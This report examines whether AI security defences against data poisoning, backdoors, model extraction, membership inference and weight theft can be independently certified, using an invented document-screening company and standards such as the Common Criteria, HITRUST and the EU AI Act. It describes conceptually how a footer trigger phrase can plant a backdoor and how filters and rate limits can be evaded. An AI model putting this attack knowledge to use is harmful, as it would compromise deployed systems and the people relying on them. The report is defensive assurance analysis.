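# Independent certification of AI security defences against poisoning and model-access attacks

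## What is to be certified, and how security certification works

In security certification, an independent laboratory examines a product against written requirements, and a public authority reviews the laboratory's work. Buyers rely on it because few can inspect a firewall or smart card themselves. The main international framework is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), which has a companion evaluation method, ISO/IEC 18045. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces the framework to 1994, when six governments in North America and Europe merged three older sets of criteria. It is usually applied to operating systems, databases, network devices and smart cards, whose security features follow rules written by people.

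Systems that learn from data fit this framework less well. Attackers can tamper with the training data, or query the system and study its answers, and many defences against these attacks work only some of the time. It is an open question whether a laboratory can certify such a defence, and how useful the certificate would be.

### How a model learns, and how people attack it

A learned model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. The developer does not write the rule by which the model decides. Instead the developer supplies examples, each with the right answer attached, and a training program adjusts the weights until the model's answers come close to the right ones. Write $f_w(x)$ for the output of a model with weights $w$ on an input $x$, and $y$ for the right answer. Training then searches for weights that make the average error over $n$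 examples small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how far an output lies from the right answer. This search produces no code that a person could read to find out how the model will treat the next input. The decision pattern comes from the data rather than explicit programming, a difference from ordinary software that *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) also stresses. The developer can instead test the model on fresh examples and count the correct answers. If it answers 970 out of 1,000 correctly, the developer has learned that it is right about 97 per cent of the time on inputs resembling those 1,000. The developer still doesn't know which other inputs it will get wrong until somebody tries them.

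In an invented example, a company sells a document-screening model through an online interface. Customers submit documents, and the model marks each one to be passed or held for a person to read. Every month the company retrains the model on a million documents, some of which it gathers from the public web. All figures about this product are illustrative.

Poisoning means tampering with training data or pre-trained components to change what a model learns. In the formula, the attacker chooses some of the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ so that the search for a small average error ends at weights that suit the attacker. The screening company is exposed because it collects documents from strangers, so anyone who can publish a page that the company's software will find may get a document into next month's training set. A poisoner may want the model to perform worse in general or to let one particular sort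 of document pass.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the poisoned documents all carry an odd phrase in the footer and the label "pass". The retrained model may then pass any document with that phrase while treating all others as before. The company's own accuracy test would still show 97 per cent, since no ordinary test document contains the phrase. A backdoor can also come from earlier in the supply chain. If the company builds on a language model it downloaded, the backdoor may already be in the weights, and inspecting the million documents will not find it.

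Model-access attacks leave the training data alone and go after the finished model. In the theft of weights, an intruder or an insider copies the file in which the weights are stored, and from then on owns a working copy of the product. Copying through queries gets to a similar place without touching any file: the attacker submits a great many documents as an ordinary customer, records the answers, and trains a substitute model on the resulting pairs. (The research literature calls this model extraction.)

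The other two model-access attacks target the people and organisations whose documents the company used to train the model. In training data reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the content of those documents from the model, such as a name and an account number from a contract. In a membership test, the attacker already has a record and only tries to find out whether it was in the training data, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. If the company had trained the model on letters from a fraud investigation, learning that a person's letter was among them would by itself reveal that person's connection to the investigation.

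Theft of weights is the only one of these attacks that resembles a conventional break-in, and conventional controls such as encryption and access rights apply to it directly. Someone copying the model through queries may send only requests that the interface allows, and only the pattern across thousands of them is suspicious. A defence therefore has to classify patterns of requests, and it will sometimes make errors, as a filter for poisoned documents will.

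### Who takes part, and what they agree to examine

A Common Criteria evaluation involves four parties. The sponsor commissions the evaluation and must ensure that the laboratory receives the evidence. The developer makes the product and produces most of that evidence. The evaluator, a laboratory, examines the product, and the evaluation authority runs the national scheme, monitors the laboratory and issues the certificate. To guard against undue influence, these must be separate entities, except that the developer may also be the sponsor. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, takes up an older complaint by security economists about this arrangement, that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a commercial reason not to examine the product too closely.

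Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, each member country accepts certificates issued by the others, so a vendor can have a product evaluated once and sell it in many countries. Sun and colleagues counted 31 members in March 2021, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them. Members are required to recognise evaluations only up to a set depth, so a more demanding certificate is not automatically recognised in full abroad.

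Before testing, the parties must agree on the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, version and configuration the laboratory will examine. Its boundary may differ from that of the product the customer buys. The screening company could draw the boundary around the collection of documents, the filter for poisoned ones, the training process, the stored weights and the online interface, or around the interface alone. Patel describes two mistakes from practice. A boundary that is too wide commits the vendor to evidence it cannot produce, and one that is too narrow yields a certificate that omits the parts customers depend on.

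Two documents record the decision. A protection profile is a reusable statement of threats and security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. A security target is the same kind of statement for one particular product, and the laboratory judges the product only against it. Both start from the threats to be countered, the policies to be followed and the assumptions made about the product's surroundings. The writers use these to derive objectives, which they divide between the product and its environment, and then derive requirements from the objectives. The assumptions deserve scepticism. If the screening company's security target assumed that all training documents are genuine, the rules would allow the company to earn a certificate without any evidence about poisoning.

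The requirements are of two kinds, functional and assurance. A functional requirement states what the product's security features must do, such as encrypt stored files, keep an audit log or refuse a login. An assurance requirement states what evidence and checking must support the claim that the features do this. For example, the developer may have to supply a description of the design, or the laboratory may have to repeat some of the developer's tests. Sun and colleagues list eleven classes of functional requirement and eight of assurance requirement. A product can have elaborate security features that received only a cursory check, or very limited features that a laboratory spent a year checking.

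### What the laboratory does

An evaluation often begins with an informal check of whether the product has a chance of passing. The evaluator then receives the evidence and keeps it under version control. The evaluator may read drafts but may not base a verdict on them. The formal work starts with the security target, because a confused or contradictory claim there would make the rest of the evaluation pointless. The evaluator next examines the development documents, which describe the interfaces and, in deeper evaluations, the internal design. The evaluator also examines the user guidance and how the developer manages the product's life cycle, including how it labels versions and gets the product to the customer intact.

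The evaluation method prescribes small steps, called work units, for each assurance requirement, and the verbs in them have fixed meanings. "Check" means to reach a verdict by simple comparison, which needs no expertise, while "examine" means to reach one by expert analysis. The aim is for another laboratory to reach the same result from the same evidence.

Patel, who evaluated network and server products at an accredited laboratory in the United States, describes the hands-on work from personal experience, mostly between 2019 and 2021, and makes no claim about how often each difficulty occurs. The evaluator unpacks the device and follows the vendor's instructions to set it up as the security target specifies. Sometimes the instructions are wrong, and the evaluator has to do a factory reset. Once the device is running, the evaluator checks whether it behaves as the security target claims.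 For example, the security target may list twelve cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods that a device offers for a connection), while the network traffic shows nine.

Much of the remaining work involves making the device refuse something. The evaluator builds a broken digital certificate, presents it, and checks whether the device rejects it and does so for the right reason. Refusals are harder to document than successful connections, which leave a clear record. When the device rejects a password on an encrypted channel, the connection closes with no visible cause, so the evaluator has to explain the rejection in their notes.

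Vulnerability analysis is less strictly prescribed. In evaluations against a protection profile, as Patel describes them, the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses that might apply, forms hypotheses from them and tests these on the product. The product must withstand an attacker with a stated attack potential, which is a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack takes. A method can prescribe this search but can't ensure that the evaluator discovers a flaw nobody has thought of. The depth of the analysis depends on the evaluator's skill and the time left in the schedule. Researchers once defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. Evaluators would have to rely far more on this discretionary work for the newer attacks on learned models than they do for a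 router, because published techniques change quickly and successful inputs are found by experiment.

Each verdict starts as inconclusive and becomes a pass or a fail once the evaluator has finished the work units under it. The overall result is a pass if and only if every constituent verdict is a pass, so one failed element fails the requirement it belongs to, then the class, then the whole evaluation. After a fail, the evaluator writes an observation report that names the problem and the party who must resolve it. The vendor may then change the product or, as in cases that Patel cites from the public record, amend the security target to fit the product and have it reviewed again.

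After the evaluation, the evaluator sends an evaluation technical report to the authority, which reviews it and decides whether to issue the certificate. The public can read the security target and a certification report, but not the technical report, which contains the detailed justification. The process takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The certificate shows only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of the product in one configuration against the requirements in one security target, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. It does not guarantee that the product has no vulnerabilities.

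### Assurance levels and editions

The standard groups its assurance requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Each level adds to the one below it by having the laboratory see more of the product, test more of it, or assume a more capable attacker. The summary below draws on Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022), where "semi-formal" means written in a restricted notation with defined meanings and "formal" means mathematical.

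| Level | Main material that the laboratory studies | Testing | Attacks that the product must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Interface specification and user guidance | The laboratory's own tests | Those suggested by a search of public sources |
| EAL2 | Also a basic description of the architecture | Also a repeated sample of the developer's tests | Basic attack potential |
| EAL3 | Also a fuller design description and controls on the development site | As EAL2, with more complete coverage | Basic |
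| EAL4 | Also a modular design and the implementation | As EAL3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal design descriptions and a more structured architecture | As EAL4, in more depth | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Also a formal model of selected security policies | As EAL5, with more rigorous coverage | High |
| EAL7 | Also a formal presentation of the high-level design | All of the developer's tests repeated | High |

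A higher level means that a product was examined more thoroughly, not that it is more secure. Sun and colleagues point out that two products at different levels may have quite different security features, and that the comparison only works if the features are the same. Thorough evaluation can also miss weaknesses. Researchers found ROCA, a weakness that made it practical to break widely used encryption keys, in chips that had been evaluated at high levels. The United States has abandoned the levels and requires exact conformance, meaning that every product in a category must meet the same protection profile, with no requirements omitted or added.

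The standard's text presents EAL4 as the highest level that a vendor is likely to find economical for an existing product line, and EAL7 as practical only for tightly focused functions that suit extensive formal analysis. Learned models are hard to evaluate at EAL4 and above for a reason other than cost. From EAL4 upwards the laboratory receives the implementation, which for ordinary software means source code whose logic an evaluator can follow. The screening company could hand over its training code and its weights, and the evaluator could read the code, but the weights would be a long table of numbers. Even with both, the evaluator could not tell which documents the model passes, or whether some phrase in a footer makes it pass them all.

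The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria was the first major revision since 2017, according to the foreword of its Part 1. It introduced exact conformance, added a Part 4 on how to specify evaluation methods for particular kinds of product, and moved the assurance levels into a new Part 5. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary by the testing laboratory atsec, new evaluations with exact conformance may use the 2017 text until the end of 2026, and evaluations under the 2022 edition may rely on protection profiles written for the older text until the end of 2027.

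ISO/IEC published a further edition of Part 1, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May 2026. Its listed changes are modest: revised terminology, better alignment between the standard and the evaluation method, more precise rules for combining modules of protection profiles, and corrections. ISO/IEC reissued the evaluation method the same month, with reviewed and updated work units, and dates the new Part 5 to April. In March 2026, the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) still listed additions for artificial intelligence as a separate project in progress.

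### A rule and a rate

One traditional functional requirement, for example, is that a product locks an account after five failed password attempts. To test it, the evaluator types a wrong password five times and then the right one. If the product lets the evaluator in, it has failed the requirement. A careful evaluator will also confirm that four failures do not lock the account and that the setting survives a restart. A handful of such trials gives good reason to believe that the rule holds for every account and every wrong password, because the same counter handles them all. At the deeper levels of evaluation, the evaluator can also read the counter's code.

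How much the rule protects depends partly on chance. An attacker with five different guesses at a randomly chosen four-digit code has a 5 in 10,000 chance of success. The evaluator does not have to certify that figure, because the requirement concerns only whether the lock closes.

Suppose the screening company's filter checks a million documents in a month, of which 1,000 are poisoned. The filter has a detection rate of 95 per cent (the share of real attacks that it catches) and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent (the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags). It then catches 950 poisoned documents, lets 50 into the training set, and flags 9,990 harmless ones. A programmer cannot fix the 50 misses as one would fix a counter that stops at six. The company can make the filter stricter, but this will usually cause more false alarms. The evaluator also cannot generalise from tested documents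 to untested ones nearly as confidently as with the counter, because catching one poisoned document is weak evidence that the filter will catch a differently written one. An attacker who knows how the filter works will write poisoned documents that it misses.

Patel attributes the difficulty to the form of the requirements. A conventional claim lists algorithms, versions or key sizes, and the tests check each item. A learned component has no such list, and Patel concludes that it is not yet clear what a functional requirement for a classifier should specify or how a laboratory would check it. This is right about the current profiles but slightly overstates the gap. Evaluations of cryptographic products already include a statistical judgement, because the laboratory needs an estimate, calculated from a large quantity of raw output, of how unpredictable the device's random-number source is.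 An estimate can therefore support a verdict, but a poisoner may study the test and adapt to it, which a random-number source does not do.

Whether a filter can be certified depends heavily on how the requirement is worded. If it reads "the product shall detect poisoned documents", a single miss is a failure, and under the all-or-nothing rule for verdicts no realistic filter would ever earn a certificate. If it reads "the product shall contain a filter for poisoned documents", a filter that catches nothing would pass. ISO/IEC's warning in the 2026 edition of Part 1 that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties can lead to "meaningless evaluation results" fits this second case well. A usable requirement has to lie between the two, and it will have to contain a number. If a laboratory plants 200 poisoned documents of its own making and the filter misses ten, what would a pass mean?

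## Choosing the kind of assessment

That question arises only if somebody plants documents, and several of the assessments available to the screening company involve no planting. An assessor may examine how the company runs its affairs (usually called certification of a management system), whether it operates a list of safeguards (attestation of controls), whether its product meets a legal requirement (conformity assessment), or how the product behaves under attack (product evaluation). A customer who sees only the final document may not notice which kind of assessment was done.

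One way to tell the kinds of assessment apart is to ask whether the assessor would discover a hypothetical fault. Suppose a software update has damaged the company's filter for poisoned documents. The filter now misses every poisoned document but still flags about 10,000 harmless ones a month, as it did before.

### Certifying how the organisation works

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI work. Auditors from a certification body read the policies, interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the policies. An annex contains reference controls, including some on the origin and quality of data. The organisation decides which controls it needs and must justify any it leaves out.

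At the screening company, the auditors might find a procedure requiring a manager to review the filter's log every month. They would check that the manager had signed the records for a few months. The damaged filter flags about as many documents as before, so its logs look normal and the manager would have signed them. The auditors would have no reason to object unless the company had decided to measure the detection rate, in which case they could ask for the results. The certificate supports the claim that the company follows a routine for handling AI risks, but it is weak evidence that any particular defence works.

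The routine is still worth having because attackers change their methods between outside assessments, and somebody at the company has to notice.

### Attesting to controls

In auditing, a control is a single safeguard, such as encrypting a file or limiting how many requests a customer can send. In an attestation, an outside assessor checks a list of controls and reports whether the organisation operates them. HITRUST, an American body that certifies information security and accredits assessors, offers an AI security certification of this type. It has up to 44 requirements and addresses 13 threats, including data poisoning, model poisoning, and the extraction and theft of models. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on which general HITRUST assessment the organisation attaches it to. Only organisations that have deployed an AI system can obtain one, so a firm that only built models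 for others would not qualify. The screening company would qualify because it runs its model as a service.

Several requirements concern access to the model: encrypting stored AI assets, restricting who can reach the model, limiting the rate of requests and reducing the precision of the answers. An assessor can settle some of these easily, since the file of weights is either encrypted or not. The assessor can also confirm that a rate limit exists, but only an experiment can show whether it is low enough to stop someone copying the model, because that depends on how many answers the copier needs.

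Under HITRUST's requirement on training data, as worded in a draft edition, the organisation must evaluate whether it needs additional measures to make its models more resistant to poisoning and to evasion, in which an attacker gives a finished model an input crafted to make it err. HITRUST's examples of such measures are adversarial training, in which the developer adds attack examples to the training set, and randomised smoothing, in which the developer adds random noise so that an attacker's small changes matter less. The organisation must document the evaluation, repeat it at least every six months and revisit it after a security incident. It must then implement whatever measures it has deemed necessary.

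Nothing here requires anyone to attack the model. The organisation does the evaluation itself, and if it decides that it needs no further measures, it doesn't have to implement any. The screening company could also release six retrained models between one evaluation and the next.

HITRUST's suggested procedures for assessors do not change this. The assessor looks for a policy, a procedure, evidence of implementation, measurements, and a process for dealing with problems. To check implementation, the assessor inspects the documents, confirms that the organisation has put in place the measures it judged necessary, and looks for evidence that it repeated the evaluation on time. The example metric for measurement is the percentage of the organisation's models that went through the evaluation. If the screening company trained 12 models last year and considered the need for measures each time,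 it scores 100 per cent, whether it uses a filter that catches 95 per cent of poisoned documents or the damaged one.

So the requirement, with the tests HITRUST suggests for it, does not measure resistance. An organisation could choose a better metric, and a conscientious assessor could press for one. A test of the filter would belong under the catalogue's separate requirement on security evaluations such as AI red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

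HITRUST says openly that it aims to manage risk and does not promise absolute security, and it expects insurance to cover some of the remaining risk. Its appeal to the breach record of the organisations it has certified is less convincing, because that record is mostly evidence about conventional break-ins. A company may also report no breach simply because it has not noticed a backdoor.

HITRUST allows an organisation to inherit controls, which means relying on a certified supplier's result. In one of its examples, a software vendor uses an OpenAI model unchanged and would probably want to inherit controls such as the security of the training data. This is sensible because the vendor cannot inspect that data, but the vendor's assessor may then never look for a backdoor in the pre-trained component. A customer would have to find out what the supplier's assessor did.

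The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, come closer to testing. The auditor must verify that adversarial testing takes place, for example for extraction and poisoning, and that the developer has dealt properly with the findings. The auditor also samples models and confirms that each underwent adversarial testing before release. This would probably reveal the damaged filter if the developer's tests included poisoned documents, because the developer's own report would show that the filter had caught none of them.

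The guidelines do not define a passing result. The developer needs criteria for accepting a new version, and the auditor checks that staff use security metrics when deciding whether to release or withdraw a model. The screening company could therefore set its threshold at 60 per cent, or test only with crude poisoned documents that almost any filter would catch. The Cloud Security Alliance expects auditors to apply professional judgement, and a good auditor would object to such a test, but another might accept it. Auditors are also supposed to obtain existing reports, including those on ISO/IEC 42001, as evidence of independent assessment. They should check what those reports cover, because a report on the company's routines may otherwise be used to support a claim about its defences.

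### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary list of 13 principles, which range from staff training to the disposal of old models. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, published a specification based on it in April 2025. In December, ETSI upgraded the specification to a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt. The provisions are almost the same in both texts. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

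The provision on public training data is based on the premise that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. Developers therefore shall document where and how they obtained the data and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. For the screening company, this could mean several hundred thousand entries a month. If a researcher later reports that somebody planted poisoned pages on a certain site in March, the company can look up whether it trained on them. An assessor can check the record easily by picking documents from the training set and asking for their entries. The record shortens the time a known attack continues to do damage, though it does not prevent the poisoning.

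On model access, a developer that offers an interface to outside customers shall apply controls against attacks through it, such as request rate limits. Developers shall also give confidential weights proportionate protection. The provision closest to a real test is only a recommendation that developers evaluate whether the model's outputs let users reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data. Using independent security testers is also only a recommendation, so a company can conform without any outsider having attacked its product.

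The most ambitious provision requires developers and operators to design and implement AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. It sets no numerical threshold, so, like the badly worded filter requirements in the previous section, it requires either perfection or, on a loose reading, almost nothing. Another provision states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, which favours the loose reading. ETSI's companion specification on conformity assessment, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to the news service WiredGov. The tests in that document will largely determine whether two assessors would reach the same verdict on this provision.

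### Conformity assessment under law

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 2024. Its cybersecurity duty for AI systems applies to those classed as high-risk, which depends mainly on the provider's intended purpose for the system. The screening company's model is normally high-risk if the company markets it to employers for filtering job applications, because recruitment is on the Act's list, but probably not if the company sells the same model for sorting commercial contracts.

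Article 15(5) requires a high-risk system to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, crafted inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Most model-access attacks count as confidentiality attacks, so the article covers them as well as poisoning. However, resilience is a matter of degree, and the words "where appropriate" let the provider argue that it does not need a particular measure.

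Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, including recruitment. The provider verifies its own quality management and technical documentation and signs a declaration of conformity, and no outsider has to examine the system beforehand.

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out such checks. Providers of certain biometric systems need one if they have not fully applied the relevant standards. Providers may also need one if their AI is part of a product, such as a medical device, that requires third-party approval under its own legislation. Notified bodies can obtain the training and test data, demand further tests, and run tests themselves if the provider's do not satisfy them. If all other means fail, they can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. A notified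 body could therefore plant the 200 poisoned documents, but the Act does not specify how many the filter would have to catch.

An amending law has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The legislators left the detail to technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing such a standard for Article 15(5), numbered prEN 18282. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, applies the Act's five verbs in turn to each kind of attack.

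The screening company could apply all five to data poisoning. It might prevent some attacks by collecting only from sites it knows, detect others with its filter, respond to an alarm by stopping that month's retraining, and resolve the problem by removing the poisoned documents and training again from a clean copy. The draft defines control as limiting, containing or managing the consequences over time, which here could mean having a person read a random sample of the documents that the model passes. The division is useful for certification because a filter that misses 5 per cent of poisoned documents need not be the company's only protection, and an assessor can ask what happens to the ones it misses.

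The draft has a separate clause on verification and testing. Its headings include poisoning resistance testing, confidentiality testing, red-team testing, acceptance criteria, and the events in a system's life that trigger new tests. This is much closer to what a laboratory needs than HITRUST's requirement on training data. But the parts on poisoning resistance and acceptance criteria each take up less than a page, which leaves little room for anything as detailed as the work units of the Common Criteria.

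According to its scope, the draft provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. But the introduction allows a provider to use an alternative where a technique is not reasonably attainable, and to justify the choice in its documentation. The draft also states that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". That is fair, because no testing could support such a guarantee. The freedom to use alternatives is more worrying when the provider assesses itself, because nobody outside the company has to accept the justification before the product goes on sale.

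In mid-2026, prEN 18282 was still a draft. It went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment, on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the target date. The catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date and lists the draft as not harmonised. If that timetable holds, providers will have less than eleven months to apply the standard before the first of the new deadlines. They will get the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited the standard.

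The draft partly fills a gap that is several years old. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) found that existing standards did not seem to cover the traceability of data and AI components, or metrics for properties such as robustness. They also noted a lack of standards on the competences and tools of the people who carry out conformity assessments. ETSI's rules on documenting public training data have since dealt with some of the traceability problem. Metrics are harder, probably because, as the 2023 report noted, parts of the field were still being researched and might not be mature enough to standardise exhaustively.

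California's laws cover these defences only marginally. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft and alteration, but does not require them to hire an auditor. As enacted, this applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, so the screening company is far outside its scope. California's privacy regulations do require certain businesses to undergo a yearly cybersecurity audit, but that audit covers how they protect personal information through controls such as authentication, encryption and access management. An auditor working from that list might examine who can open the file of weights, but would have no reason to measure what the filter catches.

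### Whether the EU will certify AI

A provider that wants an independent verdict might prefer a European certificate to its own declaration. Under the AI Act, if a product has a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme that the Commission has cited for this purpose, authorities presume that it meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. ENISA's *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (2024) presented certification as a possible route to this presumption. However, no scheme for AI exists. According to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*, the EU has formally adopted only one scheme since 2019, based on the Common Criteria, while schemes for cloud services, 5G and digital identity have stalled.

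In slides from 2024 on a feasibility study, ENISA listed what a certificate for AI would need: additional functional and assurance components and suitable protection profiles for the Common Criteria scheme, and new evaluation standards for machine learning. ENISA called the results encouraging but stressed that this was not a full-fledged scheme. Its certification update a year later (ENISA, 2025) showed the Common Criteria scheme and schemes for digital wallets, managed security services, cloud services and 5G, but none for AI.

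The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), made in January, would replace the law on which the schemes rest and could speed up the process. According to Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026), new schemes would take 12 months to develop by default, and companies could use them voluntarily to demonstrate compliance with EU legislation. The proposal would make a scheme for AI easier to create, but it does not commission one.

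The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) includes an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, planned for 2027. It will mainly address systemic risk from the most advanced general-purpose models, such as their misuse for cyberattacks, and the Commission specifies that it will not be a conformity assessment body. A certificate covering the screening company's filter therefore appears to have got no further than ENISA's feasibility study. If one is introduced, ENISA's list suggests that it would be an extension of the Common Criteria scheme.

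### Evaluating the product, and making the choice

In a product evaluation, the laboratory tests the product directly. It could add poisoned documents to the company's collection, run the retraining and count how many got through. The damaged filter would fail this test. The laboratory could also send queries to the interface and see how good a copy of the model it can train from the answers. A pass supports a claim about behaviour, namely that the version tested reached the stated figure against the attacks the laboratory tried.

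That claim is narrow and expensive to establish. It does not cover what the company does after the laboratory leaves, and within a month the company will have retrained the model. Results against last year's attacks may also be a poor guide to results against next year's, which is the best argument for assessing the company's routines and controls instead. That argument would be stronger if such assessments measured how well the company keeps up with new attacks, but a company can do well in them without knowing its own detection rate. A product evaluation with a numerical requirement makes the company find out what that rate is.

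The screening company can use more than one kind of assessment. Controls on stored weights and access rights change slowly, so they suit attestation. The filter's effectiveness and the product's resistance to copying are matters of degree, so someone needs to test them with attacks. If the company sells to recruiters, it will have to assess itself under the AI Act anyway, and a laboratory's results would be much better evidence for its technical documentation than its own opinion of the filter. Buyers who have time for only one question should ask whether anyone outside the company has attacked the product, and how often the attacks succeeded.

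| Assessment | What the assessor inspects | What a pass supports | Would the damaged filter come to light? | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certification (ISO/IEC 42001) | Policies, responsibilities and records of reviews | The organisation has a routine for AI risks and follows it | Only if the company had chosen to measure detection | Customers want evidence of orderly governance across many AI systems |
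| HITRUST certification | Evidence on up to 44 requirements | The organisation operates the listed safeguards | Not through the training-data requirement, but perhaps through red teaming | The main worries are stored weights and access rights |
| Audit under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Processes, test reports and a sample of models | Attack tests took place and the developer dealt with the findings | Probably, if the tests included poisoned documents | The company already runs such tests and wants an outsider to check them |
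| Conformance with the ETSI standard | Records of data sources, interface controls and security tests | The company follows a public baseline | Not necessarily, though the records help to trace a known attack | A buyer wants a common minimum from many suppliers |
| Self-assessment under the AI Act | The provider's own documentation, checked by the provider | The provider declares that it conforms | Only if the provider looks for the fault | Compulsory for most listed high-risk uses |
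| Notified body under the AI Act | Documentation and data, with the body's own tests where needed | An independent body accepts that the system conforms | Possibly, if the body tests the filter | Compulsory for some biometric systems and regulated products |
| Product evaluation | The product itself, under attack | One version met a stated figure against the attacks tried | Yes, if the requirement contains a detection rate | A buyer needs evidence that the defence works |

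## Writing the protection profile

If the screening company chooses a product evaluation, someone has to specify what the laboratory should test. The company could do this alone, in a security target for its own product. A protection profile is more useful to buyers because competing products then face the same requirements, and no vendor sets its own. Ideally, vendors, customers and laboratories would write it together.

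### The product in full

The invented screening company has 300 customers, including law firms, insurers and recruiters. Its model marks about 8 per cent of ordinary documents as "hold" and the rest as "pass". The largest customer sends 40,000 documents a month.

Every month a program called the collector gathers a million documents, 600,000 from archives that the company licenses and 400,000 from the public web. Clerks have labelled the licensed documents by hand. A program labels the web documents using category tags on each page, so whoever writes a page influences its label. The filter, which has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, then excludes flagged documents from training.

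Each month the company produces a new file of weights by training a language model it downloaded from a public repository. It keeps this file encrypted on servers rented from a cloud provider, and eight employees can open it. Customers reach the model only through the query gateway, a program that checks the customer's key, counts the requests, passes the document to the model and returns the answer. The answer currently includes a confidence score as well as the mark.

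### Where to draw the boundary

The laboratory takes for granted whatever the writers leave outside the target of evaluation. Each omission therefore adds an assumption, and the product can hold a valid certificate even if that assumption is false.

| Part left out | Assumption that takes its place | What could still happen to a certified product |
|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline (collector, filter, training program) | The weights come from clean data | Somebody's web pages plant a backdoor |
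| Stored weights | Nobody copies or replaces the file | An employee sells the file, or an intruder swaps in a doctored one |
| Query gateway | Customers query the model only for their own screening | A customer copies the model with automated queries |
| Hosting | The cloud provider keeps intruders off its servers | Somebody who controls a server reads the weights from its memory |

Leaving out the hosting probably does the least harm, because the provider can have its own security assessment and the screening company could not produce evidence about the provider's buildings and staff. Leaving out the training pipeline would simplify the evaluation most, because the laboratory would only have to examine a finished model. But the company replaces that model within a month, while the pipeline's software may stay the same for a year.

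The developer of the downloaded language model has no reason to give the laboratory design documents, so a boundary that includes the model's whole history would require evidence the company cannot get. If the writers leave the model out entirely, they assume that it has no backdoor. A workable compromise is to include what the company does with the downloaded file, such as checking that nobody has altered it since publication and testing it for backdoors, and to leave out how the developer made it.

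### What the MindSpore certificates cover

The Dutch certification scheme has already certified a product of this general kind, Huawei's MindSpore, an open-source framework for building and running machine-learning models. The scheme certified version 1.2 at EAL2 in April 2022 and version 1.9 at EAL4 in April 2024, both with an extra requirement on procedures for reporting flaws. SGS Brightsight, a laboratory in Delft, carried out both evaluations.

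Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) excludes the framework's two main uses from the evaluation: training a model on a dataset and running a trained model on new inputs. The evaluation covers two functions of an add-on library called MindArmour. One produces adversarial images, which look unchanged to a person but make a model misclassify them. The other retrains image-recognition models to resist such images. Evasion is the only threat listed, and Huawei notes that the evaluation concerns general methods of attack and defence, not the individual models people build.

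Huawei addresses poisoning only indirectly, by assuming that application developers will use a trusted training dataset. It also assumes that the surrounding computers are configured securely enough to keep attackers away from stored and transmitted assets, which leaves the theft of weights outside the evaluation. Huawei describes MindArmour's modules for privacy-protected training and for measuring leakage with membership tests, but none of the security requirements covers them. The certificate therefore provides no evidence about poisoning or model-access attacks.

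As a framework vendor, Huawei can fairly say that it cannot control what data its users choose. The screening company chooses its own data, so it cannot make the same argument.

MindSpore's announcement of the first certificate, titled "World's First Trustworthy AI Framework Certified with CC EAL2+", lists capabilities including model encryption, federated learning and explainability. Only the robustness functions, which are also listed, correspond to anything in the requirements. A buyer would have to read the security target to find this out.

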